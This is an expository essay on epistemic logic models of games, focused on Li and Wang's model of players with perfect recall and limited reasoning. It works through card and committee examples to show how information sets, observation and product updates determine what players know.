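# Perfect recall and limited reasoning in epistemic models of games

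## Games in tree form and the possible-worlds account of knowledge

Epistemic models of games are mathematical descriptions of what each player knows at each point of play. They draw on game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on several people's choices, and epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. Many of these models assume that players forget nothing but draw only some of the conclusions available to them. In such a model, a card player who has seen the three of spades played always remembers that no opponent still holds it. But when an opponent raises the stakes, the same player does not conclude that the opponent has a strong hand, because that would require a view about why people raise.

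In *From rules to runs*, Li and Wang (2015) model players who "can perfectly recall but have limited reasoning power". A player's knowledge depends only on earlier knowledge, what the player personally observes and the information that the rules provide, so a player learns nothing by reasoning about what another player was trying to achieve. Stating exactly what such a player knows requires a way to represent the game and a definition of knowledge.

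### Games as trees

An extensive-form game is a game drawn as a tree. Each node is a point in the game, the branches leaving it are the moves available to the player whose turn it is, and a path from the root to a tip is one complete play. Harold Kuhn gave the general definition in 1953, extending an earlier one by John von Neumann.

Two moves are enough for a useful example. Player 1 picks a or b, player 2 then picks c or d, and the game ends. Li and Wang introduce their subject with a tree of this shape, and van Benthem and Liu (2004), in *Diversity of Logical Agents in Games*, attach a winner to each of the four plays:

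| | Player 2 picks c | Player 2 picks d |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks a | Player 1 wins | Player 2 wins |
| Player 1 picks b | Player 2 wins | Player 1 wins |

If player 2 sees the first move, player 2 can always win by answering a with d and b with c. Now suppose that player 1 writes the move on a slip of paper and lays it face down. The nodes, moves and winners are the same, but player 2 no longer has a safe reply, since c loses after a and d loses after b. This hidden version is in effect matching pennies, in which two people each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. People usually show the coins at the same moment, but it makes no difference that player 1 moves first here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that "simultaneous" choice in game theory is an assumption about what the players know of each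 other's choices, not about timing.

Game theorists mark the difference by drawing a bubble around the nodes that a player cannot tell apart when moving, which together form an information set. In the hidden version, player 2's two nodes form one information set, and in the open version, each node is an information set by itself. The textbook definition in Bonanno (2015), *Game Theory*, requires that the player have the same moves available at every node of the set, since otherwise the player could tell the nodes apart by their moves, and that no node of the set lie on the path to another. It also requires perfect recall.

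A game has perfect information when every information set contains a single node, as in chess, and imperfect information when at least one contains two or more, as in poker. Perfect information differs from perfect recall. Poker players lack perfect information because they cannot see each other's cards, but they have perfect recall as long as none of their uncertainty comes from forgetting. The tree represents the shuffle as a first move by a fictitious player, Nature, with a probability on each branch.

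An information set represents what a player knows as well as what she does not know. In one of Bonanno's examples, Ann picks a red or a black card, shows it to Bob and lays it face down. Carla then enters the room, Bob tells her a colour, truthfully or not, and she guesses the colour of the card. Carla has four nodes, one for each combination of Ann's pick and Bob's statement. They fall into two information sets, one for each colour Bob can name, so she knows what Bob told her but not which colour Ann picked.

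A player's strategy specifies one choice for every information set. Carla has two information sets and two possible guesses at each, so she has four strategies, including "repeat whatever Bob says". If she could see the card, her four nodes would be separate information sets and she would have sixteen strategies. In the two-move tree, player 2 has four strategies when the first move is open, including the only one that always wins. When the first move is hidden, player 2 has two strategies, and the winning one is no longer available.

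Logicians call a strategy uniform if it prescribes the same move in any two situations that the player cannot distinguish. Bonanno illustrates this restriction with a job offer. An employer has interviewed Yvonne and Fran for one position and will phone one of them, then phone the other if the first declines, without revealing which call it is. Yvonne would most like to accept a first offer (utility 2), would next prefer to go without the job (1), and would least like to take a job that Fran turned down (0). She would therefore like to accept a first call and decline a second, but she has no such strategy because she cannot tell which call she is receiving.

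According to *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019), all the additional complexity of solving games with imperfect information comes from requiring a player to make the same choice at every node in an information set. With perfect information, one can work backwards from the ends of the tree and settle each node separately. Nodes that share an information set have to be settled together, and the best move at one may be the worst at another.

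A bubble around two nodes does not show why the player cannot tell them apart. Li and Wang list three things it might mean in the hidden game: player 2 receives no information from the game about where play stands, player 2 cannot distinguish the history a from the history b, or player 2 did not observe the choice. The first is about the rules, while the others are about what the player can remember, infer or see. Separating these meanings requires a definition of knowledge that does not start from the bubbles.

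### Knowledge as truth in every situation left open

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 to interpret knowledge in terms of possible worlds. In the variant most common in economics and computer science, two worlds are linked when the agent cannot tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces this variant back at least to a 1984 paper by Lehmann.

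The model consists of a set of situations and, for each player i, an indistinguishability relation ∼ᵢ between them. To write s ∼ᵢ t is to say that player i, when in s, lacks the information to rule out t. (The player may understand perfectly well that s and t differ. What is missing is anything to show which of them is the actual one.) Knowledge then has a one-line definition:

Kᵢ p is true in s exactly when p is true in every situation t such that s ∼ᵢ t.

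The formula Kᵢ p reads "player i knows that p". New information removes links, and with fewer situations left open the player knows more.

The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* illustrates this with a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each and the third stays face down, so there are six possible deals. Let AB be the deal in which player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. In AB, player 1 sees A and can rule out every deal except AB and AC. Player 1 therefore knows that player 2 holds B or C, but not which.

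Player 1's relation links two deals whenever player 1 holds the same card in both. This is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive (every deal matches itself), symmetric (if s matches t, then t matches s) and transitive (if s matches t and t matches u, then s matches u). According to the chapter, the same is true wherever a player's information alone determines which situations the player considers possible. An equivalence relation sorts the situations into separate cells, and the player knows which cell contains the actual situation but cannot distinguish the situations within it.

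They also fix how knowledge behaves, and the proofs are short:

- What a player knows is true. By reflexivity the actual situation is among those the player cannot rule out, so anything true in all of them is true in fact.
- A player who knows p knows that they know it. Suppose p is true in every situation linked to s. Take any t linked to s and any u linked to t. By transitivity u is linked to s, so p is true in u. Hence the player knows p in t as well, and t was arbitrary.
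- A player who does not know p knows that they do not. In that case p is false in some u linked to s. For any t linked to s, symmetry and transitivity link t to u, so the player does not know p in t either.

The last two properties are called positive and negative introspection, and both can fail when the relation is not an equivalence. Imagine a row of paint samples in which a person cannot tell adjacent samples apart but can distinguish samples two places apart. Someone looking at sample 1 can rule out everything except 1 and 2, and so knows that the number is at most 2. At sample 2 they could not rule out 3, and so would not know this. Since the person at sample 1 cannot rule out being at sample 2, they know that the number is at most 2 without knowing that they know it. Players do not confuse similar cards or announced moves in this way, so an equivalence relation is a reasonable choice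 for games.

The definition also has the awkward effect that players know every logical consequence of what they know. Players' reasoning in Li and Wang's model is therefore limited because they don't consider other players' goals and strategies, not because their logic is weak.

With the definition in hand, the hidden version of the two-move game turns out to contain two kinds of knowledge that ordinary speech runs together. Suppose player 1 has played b. Player 2's relation links the situation after b with the situation after a. In each of them one of player 2's moves wins, so player 2 knows that c wins or d wins. But c does not win after a, so player 2 does not know that c wins, and d does not win after b, so player 2 does not know that d wins. With ⟨c⟩Win₂ for "playing c leads to a win for player 2", van Benthem and Liu's formulas come to this:

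K₂(⟨c⟩Win₂ ∨ ⟨d⟩Win₂) is true, while K₂⟨c⟩Win₂ and K₂⟨d⟩Win₂ are both false.

Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto*, which means knowing that a general statement holds. Player 2 lacks *de re* knowledge, which is knowledge about a particular thing, in this case a particular move. Player 1, who has no uncertainty anywhere in this tree, does know that c would win for player 2.

Before play starts, player 2 even knows the whole recipe, d after a and c after b. The recipe is also correct in the hidden game, but player 2 cannot use it there because it depends on a fact that player 2 never learns. Van Benthem and Liu cite a general result behind this, which van Benthem proved in 2001. In finite games with imperfect information, the uniform strategies are exactly those that can be written as a program in which every test is of whether the player knows something. Such a program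 can include "If I know that player 1 chose a, play d" but not "If player 1 chose a, play d". In the hidden game, the condition in the permitted instruction is never true.

### Knowledge about what others know

Kᵢ p is itself a statement that is true in some situations and false in others, so players can have knowledge about it. In the three-card game, suppose the deal is again AB. Player 1 considers AB and AC possible. In AB, player 2 holds B and cannot exclude CB; in AC, player 2 holds C and cannot exclude BC. Either way, player 2 is unsure of player 1's card, so player 1 knows that player 2 does not know that player 1 holds A. Player 1 can rule out BC by looking at their own card, but the model must still include it because, for all player 1 knows, player 2 considers it possible.

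Common knowledge is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Each further "everyone knows" amounts to one more step along the links, so a fact is common knowledge in a situation exactly when it is true in every situation that some chain of links reaches from there, whichever players the links belong to. In the card game the links form a ring:

AB – AC – BC – BA – CA – CB – AB

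The links around the cycle alternate between player 1's and player 2's, starting with player 1's link between AB and AC. Every deal is reachable from every other, so a fact about the deal is common knowledge only if it holds in all six. One such fact is that if player 1 holds B, player 2 holds A or C.

The ring also shows that a fact can be mutual knowledge without being common knowledge. In AB both players know that the deal is not BA, since each sees a card that rules it out, and each knows that the other knows this. But BA is three steps away, so the third level of knowledge fails. Player 1 cannot exclude AC, in which player 2 could not exclude BC, in which player 1 could not exclude BA. So player 1 does not know that player 2 knows that player 1 knows that the deal is not BA.

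In the hidden two-move game the chains are much shorter. Once player 1 has moved, they reach only two situations, the one after a and the one after b. In both, player 2 has a winning move but does not know which move it is. Both facts are therefore common knowledge, and player 1 knows that player 2 has to guess. The shape of the tree is common knowledge too. Van Benthem and Liu express this as a condition on the relation, that a player can confuse the actual node only with other nodes of the same tree. Dropping the condition gives what they call "misty games", in which players need not know what their own moves are or what sort of opponent they face.

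## Where a player's knowledge comes from: prior information, observation and the rules

An information set can mean two different things, and a small card game shows the difference. The deck again has three cards, with one dealt to each player and the third face down on the table. Player 1 can now keep their card or swap it for the one on the table. Player 2 sees whether player 1 swaps but does not see the cards. Then both players show their cards, and A beats B, which beats C.

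Suppose the deal is AB and player 1 swaps, so player 1 now holds C. A newcomer who looked at player 1's hand at this point would learn only that player 2 holds A or B. Player 1 held A a moment ago and so knows that player 2 must hold B. The situation in which player 2 holds A and the one in which player 2 holds B should share an information set for player 1 if the set records what player 1 observes at that point, but not if it records what player 1 can tell apart.

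Li and Wang distinguish two readings of information sets. On the rule reading, information sets are part of the rules and describe the information that players receive from the game. On the run reading, they describe the uncertainty that players have while playing. According to Li and Wang, most game theorists accept the rule reading, but two standard ideas about information sets fit it poorly. One is the requirement that strategies be uniform. A player who receives the same information at two nodes but has worked out which node they are at has no reason to make the same move at both. The other is perfect recall, because the information players receive from the game does not depend on whether they remember it.

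Li and Wang also describe a game that can loop. Player 2 reaches one of two states without knowing which, makes a move, and later returns to the same pair of states. The rules provide the same information on both visits, but they don't determine whether player 2 is still unsure the second time. That depends on what player 2 remembers and concludes from the moves in between.

In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2022) give the example of Alice, who leaves home and then cannot remember whether she locked the door. She can go back and check or carry on. Her game tree has the same shape as that of the two-move game with the face-down slip of paper, even though a person with a better memory would not share Alice's uncertainty, while anyone in player 2's position would be uncertain.

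### Kuhn's wording and the separation principle

A sentence in Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper mixes the two readings. As Battigalli and Generoso quote it, perfect recall amounts to assuming that every player is "allowed by the rules of the game" to remember everything they knew and every choice they made at earlier moves. They reply that it is unclear how rules could prevent anyone from remembering, because memory belongs to the player. A rule can ban note-taking or remove the scoreboard, but that only changes what the player can observe.

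Battigalli and Generoso conclude from this that a formal description of the rules should not depend on the personal features of whoever plays. They call this the separation principle. Game theorists already treat preferences this way. The rules of a game played for money specify who receives how much, and each player's attitude to risk is added afterwards as a utility function. Battigalli and Generoso propose that a player's memory should also be described separately from the rules.

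Their chess example illustrates the principle. In a friendly game between amateurs, the players see each move and the resulting position, but nobody keeps a record. In a tournament or on an online platform, both players can consult a log of all the moves. In blind chess, the players hear only the latest move and have to work out the position. A player with an excellent memory might know the whole history in all three settings, while a forgetful player knows it only where there is a log. An information set represents everything the player knows, without showing how much came from the record and how much from the player's own memory and reasoning.

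Battigalli and Generoso describe a game by the flow of messages that reaches each player, and separately describe how much of that flow the player remembers. After a series of sealed-bid auctions, for instance, the organiser might announce the latest winning bid, all the winning bids so far, or every bid that anyone has made. These are three different sets of rules, and a player under any of them could have a good or a bad memory.

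### The five parts of Li and Wang's model

Li and Wang make a similar but finer division, with two parts belonging to the rules and three to the players.

| Part | Belongs to | In the swapping game |
|---|---|---|
| Game arena | Rules | Player 1 may keep or swap; a swap exchanges player 1's card with the one on the table |
| Game information | Rules | Each player's own card, and whose turn it is |
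| Initial uncertainty | Players | Neither player knows where the other two cards are |
| Observation of moves | Players | Both players see whether player 1 swaps |
| Update mechanism | Players | Each player adds what is new to what they knew before |

The formal version of the rules is a game structure (S, R, O). S is the set of states. The swapping game has twelve states, six deals before player 1's choice and six after it. R takes a state and a move and gives the next state, so R(AB before the choice, swap) is CB after the choice. R is undefined for unavailable moves. Every available move leads to exactly one next state, and at most one player has moves at any state. S and R together make up the arena. The arena need not be a tree, so play can return to an earlier state, as it can in the circular game.

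O supplies the game information, with O(s, i) being the set of "information pieces" that player i receives at state s. When the deal is AB and player 1 has yet to choose, player 1 receives "you hold A", "you can keep" and "you can swap", and player 2 receives "you hold B" and "it is player 1's turn". For card games in general, Li and Wang would include at least the player's own hand, whose turn it is, and the cards that others have played in the current round. Players have to remember cards from earlier rounds themselves.

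Under the rules, two states s and t look the same to player i when O(s, i) = O(t, i). This definition makes the rule reading of an information set exact. After a swap from AB, player 1 receives "you hold C", and would receive the same message if player 2 held A. The definition therefore puts these two states in the same information set, even though player 1, who made the swap, can tell them apart.

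The triple contains no utilities. Li and Wang mention outcomes when they describe the arena informally, but their calculation of knowledge never uses the players' preferences over those outcomes, so the players cannot reason from one another's goals.

Initial uncertainty takes the form of an epistemic model (W, f, ∼, V). W is a set of situations, f assigns each situation a state of the game, ∼ᵢ is player i's indistinguishability relation, and V copies the game information over from the assigned state. For the swapping game, W can consist of the six deals, linked as in the original three-card game. Li and Wang impose one constraint:

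If w ∼ᵢ v, then O(f(w), i) = O(f(v), i).

A player who receives different information in two situations can tell them apart. Players may also be able to tell apart situations in which they receive the same information, because they may begin with more knowledge than the rules provide. If player 1 saw the face-down card during the deal, for example, the modeller deletes all of player 1's links and leaves O unchanged.

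The model needs f, rather than just letting W be a set of game states, because two situations can agree on every card and still differ in what somebody knows. Suppose player 1 isn't sure whether player 2 has glimpsed player 1's card. Then W needs twelve situations, two for each deal, one with the glimpse and one without. Since the cards are the same in both versions of a deal, f sends them to the same state. Player 2 has no links in the six situations with the glimpse and the usual links in the other six. Player 1's relation links all four situations in which player 1 holds the same card, so player 1 does not know whether player 2 knows player 1's card.

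The observation model is a pair (A, ↔). A is the set of moves, and a ↔ᵢ b means that player i cannot tell whether someone has just made move a or move b. When player 1 swaps in the open, neither player has a link between "keep" and "swap". If player 1 chooses under the table, then keep ↔₂ swap. Suppose player 2 holds B and player 1 has swapped. With an open swap, player 2 considers two histories possible, one starting from AB and one from CB. With a hidden choice there are four, because player 1 may have kept or swapped from either deal. In both cases player 1 may now hold A or C, so hiding the choice makes player 2 less certain of how the cards got where they are, but not of where they are now.

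Drawing from a deck works the same way in Li and Wang's account. Each card a player could draw counts as a separate move, and the opponents cannot tell those moves apart unless they cheat. Li and Wang do not require players to recognise even their own moves, since a game might make them act blindfolded.

The update mechanism defines how a player combines prior information, observations and the rules of the game after each move. It also implicitly determines how good the player's memory is.

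### What players can conclude from the procedure

Battigalli and Generoso give the example of a four-person committee that must choose between two options, U and D. Ann moves first. She can opt out, hand the matter directly to Dave, or consult Bob and Chloe, who then vote privately and at the same time. The table lists the information Dave receives when his turn comes or the meeting ends.

| What happens | Dave's message |
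|---|---|
| Ann opts out | Game over |
| Ann goes directly to Dave | Your turn: choose L or R |
| Bob and Chloe both vote U | Game over |
| Bob and Chloe both vote D | Your turn: choose L or R |
| Bob and Chloe disagree | They could not agree: break the tie by choosing U or D |

Suppose Dave receives the message about a tie. The message does not mention Ann, and Dave has not seen what she did, but he knows that she chose to consult Bob and Chloe because the procedure has them vote only if she consults them. He does not know which of them voted for U. If he instead receives "choose L or R", he cannot tell whether Ann came directly to him or consulted Bob and Chloe, who both voted for D, so these two histories form one information set.

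Dave has learned something about Ann's choice without having any view about why she made it. Anyone who knew the procedure could do the same, whatever they thought of Ann. A player with limited reasoning can therefore make this inference.

It matters that Dave hears nothing while Bob and Chloe vote. If he received a note saying "Ann has moved" when she consulted them, he would get two messages on that route and only one when she came directly to him, so he could tell the two apart by counting. Battigalli and Generoso therefore distinguish between an active player, who has a choice to make, and a merely alert one, who receives a message. Such a message would change what Dave knows, though Li and Wang end their paper wondering whether information that reaches players out of turn makes any real difference to how a game should go.

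Dave could also tell the two routes apart in Li and Wang's own framework, because its players always know how many moves have taken place. If Bob and Chloe vote one after the other, three moves precede Dave's turn on the longer route and one on the shorter. To keep Dave uncertain, a modeller would have to add two dummy moves to the shorter route.

The committee's rules determine which moves are legal as well as which messages go out. In Battigalli and Generoso's model, each message contains enough information for the player to know the available choices, and Li and Wang achieve the same result by including a player's options in O. In both models, a player can never confuse two situations that offer different options. "Legal" here means available in the tree, which differs slightly from its meaning in a rule book. In blind chess, for example, a player who has lost track of the pieces may call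 out an impossible move. Battigalli and Generoso suggest that the rules could let players call out any move and count an impossible one as a loss. The tree would then contain every impossible move a player could call out, each leading to a loss.

A player can also learn from attempting an impossible move. *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information* (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2014) describes a version of noughts and crosses in which neither player sees the other's marks. A player may try any square they have not tried before. If the square is taken, the attempt fails and the same player goes again. The only message players receive is that it is their move. A player who gets this message again immediately after trying a square can conclude that the opponent has already marked it. If no message comes, the player can conclude that it is the opponent's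 turn.

All these conclusions depend on the player knowing the rules. A new member who had not read the committee's procedure could receive the message about the tie without knowing whether Bob and Chloe vote every time. Models differ on how much players must know about the rules. In an earlier version of *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2021) assume only informally that either the messages are sentences the players understand, or each player knows at least their own available moves and what message they would receive after any course of play. That is enough for Dave to follow an instruction, but to work out what Ann did, he must also know when Bob and Chloe are entitled to vote.

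For Ann to know that Dave has worked something out, she has to know that he knows the procedure, and for Dave to know that she knows this, he has to know that she knows he knows the procedure. The same holds at each further level, so the usual assumption is that the rules are common knowledge. Li and Wang say in a footnote that the division of states induced by the game information should be common knowledge, while much of what players learn during play is not. Schiffel and Thielscher illustrate the difference with three players who all know the rules. The first learns a fact by making a move. The second always sees the first player's moves, and the third does not. The second player then knows that the first knows the fact, while the third considers it possible that the first does not.

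### GDL-II: observation written into the rules

Schiffel and Thielscher wrote the rules of their hidden noughts and crosses in GDL-II, a language for general game playing. That field aims to build programs that can play new games given only the rules. The original Game Description Language covered games such as chess, in which chance plays no part and players learn of every move immediately. GDL-II adds the keyword "random", which names an extra player that picks among its legal moves with equal probability, and the keyword "sees", which specifies what each player perceives after a move.

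These are enough to describe poker. To deal a card face down, one writes that the random player may deal any card in the deck to any player, that the card is then in that player's hand, and that the player who receives it sees it. For a card dealt face up, one writes instead that everyone sees it. What each player is uncertain about follows from a general definition, so the description does not list it. A player cannot distinguish two courses of play of the same length if, at every step, the player made the same move in both and perceived the same things.

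GDL-II has no separate way to specify initial uncertainty or an observation model. All players know the starting position, and their uncertainty comes later, from moves they do not see. Li and Wang object that the language fails to distinguish assumptions about the players from information provided by the game. This objection is fair for observation, because two people who notice different things at the same table would need two different GDL-II games. It is less fair for memory, because Schiffel and Thielscher explicitly leave open whether players memorise what they perceive and what they conclude from it. Like Battigalli and Generoso, they regard perfect recall as a property of individual players. Their definition of indistinguishability describes what a player with perfect reasoning could know in principle.

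GDL-II treats chance and ignorance separately, as the two keywords suggest. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) uses a part of GDL-II in which the random player still moves but the players have complete information about the state, as when dice are rolled in full view and everyone sees the result.

One of Schiffel and Thielscher's examples also shows why a model needs observation of moves in addition to information about states. A spy sees which of three coloured wires arms a bomb and signals a colour to a second spy, who has to cut the right wire. Signalling doesn't change the bomb, so if the second spy could distinguish only different states of the bomb, every signal would look the same and the second spy would have to guess. Even if the second spy observes the first signalling red, concluding that the red wire is the right one requires assuming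 that the first spy is trying to help, which is a strategic inference.

*Game Description Language and Dynamic Epistemic Logic Compared* (2018), by Engesser, Mattmüller and colleagues, examines whether it matters if observation is specified in the rules or in a separate model. It compares dynamic epistemic logic with a successor language, GDL-III, which Thielscher designed in *GDL-III* (2017) for games whose rules depend on what players know. In such a game, a move might be legal only for a player who knows a certain fact. In dynamic epistemic logic, the family of logics from which Li and Wang take their update, the modeller writes out who can distinguish which events.

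In one of their examples, essentially, an agent flips a switch in the next room and, if the door is open, finds out whether the lamp was on. Dynamic epistemic logic represents this with four events, one for each combination of lamp and door. The agent cannot tell apart the two events in which the door is closed, and a second agent cannot tell apart any of the four. GDL-III represents it with two "sees" rules: the agent perceives "on" if the door is open and the lamp was on, and "off" if the door is open and the lamp was off. Li and Wang's observation model cannot express this directly, because it links moves regardless of the state in which they occur. They would have to treat what the agent finds out as game information at the next state.

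Engesser and colleagues proved that large parts of GDL-III and dynamic epistemic logic can be translated into each other, so the choice between them has little effect on which games can be described and is mostly a matter of convenience. GDL-III is shorter and easier to write, while dynamic epistemic logic makes it easier to specify knowledge about other people's knowledge. Li and Wang's separate observation model is still the better tool for studying what happens when the rules stay the same but a player can observe more.

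### Shuffled decks and peeking

Li and Wang admit that their distinction between rules and players is sometimes unclear. One of the two cases they leave open is the shuffled deck. Players are unsure of the deal because the rules require someone to shuffle, so perhaps this uncertainty belongs to the rules.

For the three-card game, both treatments give the same answer. The first starts play after the deal, with six situations and the links between them already in place. The second starts before the deal, with a single situation and a first move by Nature, which has six versions that neither player can tell apart. Each player then receives their own card as game information. Player 1 can tell two deals apart only if they give player 1 different cards, so the links are the same as in the first model.

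The treatments differ when players differ in what they notice. Suppose the back of card A has a scratch on it and player 2 has noticed. When player 2 holds B or C, she can tell from the scratch whether player 1 has A or A is on the table. If the deal is treated as initial uncertainty, the modeller only has to remove the links that the scratch rules out. In GDL-II the modeller must add a "sees" rule for player 2, which makes it a different game even though the rules of the actual game have not changed. By the separation principle, the shuffle and the face-down deal belong to the rules, because they are the same for everyone, and the resulting ignorance belongs to the players. Battigalli and Generoso do not fully follow this principle themselves. Their framework represents a player's memory but not a player's eyesight, since everything a player learns is either a message received under the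 rules or the player's own action.

Even in games without a shuffle, players may be unsure of one another's aims, or even of their own. Schiffel and Thielscher handle this with a standard device due to the economist John Harsanyi. They add a fictional, unobserved move by Nature at the beginning that settles what kind of player each one is. But since the starting position and the rules are common knowledge, the list of possibilities from which Nature picked must be too, and two strangers who meet to bargain may not share such a list.

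The other case is the rule against looking at other people's cards, which Li and Wang suggest game information can encode. That works for an online platform, where the software never sends a player the opponents' cards and there is nothing else to look at. For a game played in person, it seems only partly right. Game information sets a minimum on what players know, because their uncertainty can never link states in which they receive different information, but it sets no maximum. Leaving the opponent's hand out of O does not stop anyone from seeing it. The ban takes effect in the model only if the initial uncertainty and the observation model also contain the links that an honest player would have.

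A cheat is harder to model than an honest player. Suppose player 2 draws a card and player 1 peeks. Removing player 1's links between player 2's possible draws lets player 1 know the card, but it also makes the peeking common knowledge. The observation model is the same in every situation, so player 1 can tell the draws apart in every situation that player 2 considers possible, and player 2 therefore knows that player 1 knows the card. To keep the glance secret, the model needs two copies of each draw, one with player 1 looking and one without, which player 2 cannot tell apart. Li and Wang list this among the extensions they have not yet made. A secret glance during the original deal needs no extension, because the model with twelve situations can already represent it.

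## How knowledge changes from move to move

The update mechanism in Li and Wang's model saves the modeller from having to decide separately at every stage which nodes a player can tell apart. Belle and Lakemeyer (2010), in *Reasoning about Imperfect Information Games in the Epistemic Situation Calculus*, object that hand-made information sets depend on the modeller's intuition and are "vague on where the knowledge comes from". Drawing these sets is also laborious, since a full deck gives 52 × 51 = 2,652 ways to deal one card to each of two players before anyone moves.

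### Combining situations with events

The mechanism that Li and Wang adapted is the product update, which dates from 1998. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, start from the idea that people can be unsure what has just happened in the same way that they can be unsure how things stand. They therefore give events a model of their own, which lists what might have happened and links the events that a person cannot tell apart. Each event has a precondition, a statement that must be true for the event to occur. The update then combines the old situations with the events:

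- The new situations are the pairs (s, e) in which the precondition of event e is true in the old situation s.
- A person links (s, e) to (t, f) exactly when they linked s to t before and cannot tell e from f.
- Plain facts, such as whose face is dirty, are the same in (s, e) as in s.

The running example is the puzzle of the muddy children. Three children, A, B and C, can see one another's faces but not their own, and a parent has told them that at least one of them is dirty. That leaves seven possible situations. In fact, only A and B are dirty. Both now announce that they do not know whether they are dirty, and the precondition of this event is that the announcement is true. This rules out the situations in which A alone or B alone is dirty, because that child would see two clean faces and know. Five situations remain. A can now rule out that B is the only dirty child, so he knows that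 he is dirty too, and B knows that she is by the same reasoning. C still cannot tell whether she is dirty.

Baltag and colleagues combine the two kinds of link this way because they treat uncertainty about the situation as independent of uncertainty about the event, except that some pairs are impossible. Suppose a player does not know whether an opponent holds a king or a queen, and did not notice whether the opponent drew a card or passed. The player has to consider all four pairs unless a precondition excludes one. Preconditions exclude only events that could not have occurred, so drawing with a king remains a possibility if the rules allow it, even if it would be foolish.

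### The update for games

Li and Wang make two main changes. The rules of the game replace the preconditions, so the pair (w, a) exists when move a is available at the game state f(w). Moves can also change the facts. After the move, play is at the state R(f(w), a), where the cards may be in different hands and the players may receive new information. The new links therefore depend on three conditions. Player i cannot tell (w, a) from (u, b) exactly when:

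- **Memory:** w ∼ᵢ u, so the player could not tell the situations apart before the move.
- **Observation:** a ↔ᵢ b, so the player cannot tell the moves apart.
- **Game information:** O(R(f(w), a), i) = O(R(f(u), b), i), so the rules give the player the same information in both results.

In the swapping game, player 2 holds B, and player 1 openly swaps A for C, the card on the table. Player 1 then knows where every card is. Before the swap, the model has a link for player 1 from the actual deal to the deal in which player 2 holds C. The game-information condition removes that link because, in that other deal, player 1 would have received B instead of C.

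Without the game-information condition, the link would remain, and player 1 would see a C without knowing whether it was a C or a B. In other games, a player might not know which moves were available. Without the memory condition, player 1 would know only what the current hand and the latest move reveal, and could no longer rule out that the same swap had started with player 1 holding B and player 2 holding A. Without the observation condition, player 2 would not know whether player 1 had swapped, since player 2's own card is the same either way. Player 1 would still know, because in this game swapping always changes player 1's card.

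The phrase "exactly when" implies both perfect recall and no miracles. Perfect recall means that if a player can already tell two situations apart, no later move will make the player confuse what follows from them. No miracles means that if all three conditions hold, the player still cannot tell the results apart.

The links also remain equivalence relations, because two new situations are linked when they match in three respects, and matching in each respect is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Therefore, however many moves the players make, what they know is true, and they know both what they know and what they do not know.

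Players can learn even when they cannot see an opponent's move. *Reasoning under uncertainty in the game of Cops and Robbers* (Li, Ghosh and Liu, 2025) analyses a chase along the arrows of a graph in which players see only a limited distance. In one position, the cop knows that the robber is at one of two points out of her sight, here called the corner and the exit. It is the robber's turn, and from the exit he can either stay or step into view. No arrow leads to the corner, so he cannot be there after moving, even if he was there before. He stays at the exit, and because the cop still sees nobody, she now knows he is there. Her knowledge comes from the positions she already considered possible, the arrows and the fact that he has not appeared, and the observation condition adds nothing to it.

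### A bet with three cards

A small betting game helps show how an update changes what players know about one another. Ann, Bob and Cath each receive one of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and look at it. Ann may pass with any card but may bet only with a 2 or a 3. Everyone sees her move, and Bob moves next whether she passes or bets. Under the rules, each player is told their own card, whose turn it is and, on their own turn, which moves are available.

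A deal can be written as three digits in the order Ann, Bob, Cath. The actual deal is 321. Before Ann moves, each player considers one other deal possible: 312 for Ann, 123 for Bob and 231 for Cath.

Ann bets. She could not have bet in 123 or 132, so no situation after the bet corresponds to either. The table shows the four remaining situations.

| Deal | Ann cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out | Cath cannot rule out |
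|---|---|---|---|
| 321 (actual) | 312 | no other deal | 231 |
| 312 | 321 | 213 | no other deal |
| 231 | 213 | no other deal | 321 |
| 213 | 231 | 312 | no other deal |

Bob now knows the deal. He holds the 2, so Ann had to have the 1 or the 3, and she could not have bet with the 1.

Cath does not know the deal. Her link between 321 and 231 meets all three conditions: she could not tell those deals apart before, she saw the same bet in both, and afterwards she still receives only "you hold 1" and "it is Bob's turn". She learns nothing about the cards from the bet, because she could already see from her own hand that Ann did not have the 1. But she does learn that Bob knows the deal, because he can work out the cards in both deals that she considers possible.

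Ann cannot tell the actual deal, 321, from 312. In 321 Bob knows the deal, but in 312 he holds the 1 and learns nothing about the cards, so Ann does not know whether Bob knows the deal. She does know that either Bob or Cath knows it, because in 312 Cath holds the 2 and can reason as Bob does in 321.

The remaining links form a ring, 321 – 312 – 213 – 231 – 321, so only facts that hold in all four deals are common knowledge among the three players. Two such facts are that Ann does not hold the 1 and that exactly one of Bob and Cath knows the deal. It is not common knowledge that Bob is the one who knows, because Ann does not know this. Bob's and Cath's links alone, however, connect 321 only to 231, so it is common knowledge between those two that Bob knows the deal and that Cath has the 1.

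Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi (2005), in *Playing cards with Hintikka*, reach the same four-deal structure with a spoken announcement. Their players hold clubs, hearts and spades, and Anne says that she does not have hearts. Cath, who has spades, works out the deal. Bill, who has hearts, does not, but he knows that Cath does. Ann's bet is equivalent to saying "I do not have the 1", but Bob needs only the rules to infer this from her bet, whereas Anne's listeners have to trust that she is telling the truth.

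### Changing the rules or what the players see

Now suppose that Ann may bet with any card. She still holds the 3 and bets, and the players' powers of observation and memory are unchanged. All six deals stay in the model, with all the links between them. Bob again cannot exclude 123, Cath has no reason to think that he knows more than before, and nobody has learned anything about the cards.

Belle and Lakemeyer's example is a game of this kind, with a jack, a queen and a king. Alice may claim to have the higher card whatever she holds. If she makes the claim and Bob has the king, he still thinks she could have either the jack or the queen. He knows from his king alone that he will win if he challenges her.

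Players also learn nothing about the cards when Ann passes in the three-player game, because she may pass in every deal. This is true whether she may bet with any card or only with a 2 or a 3. Experienced players might suspect that someone who passes has a weak card, but that is a strategic inference, which is not part of the update. As long as the cards stay where they are and everyone sees the move, the update removes only deals in which the move would have been illegal.

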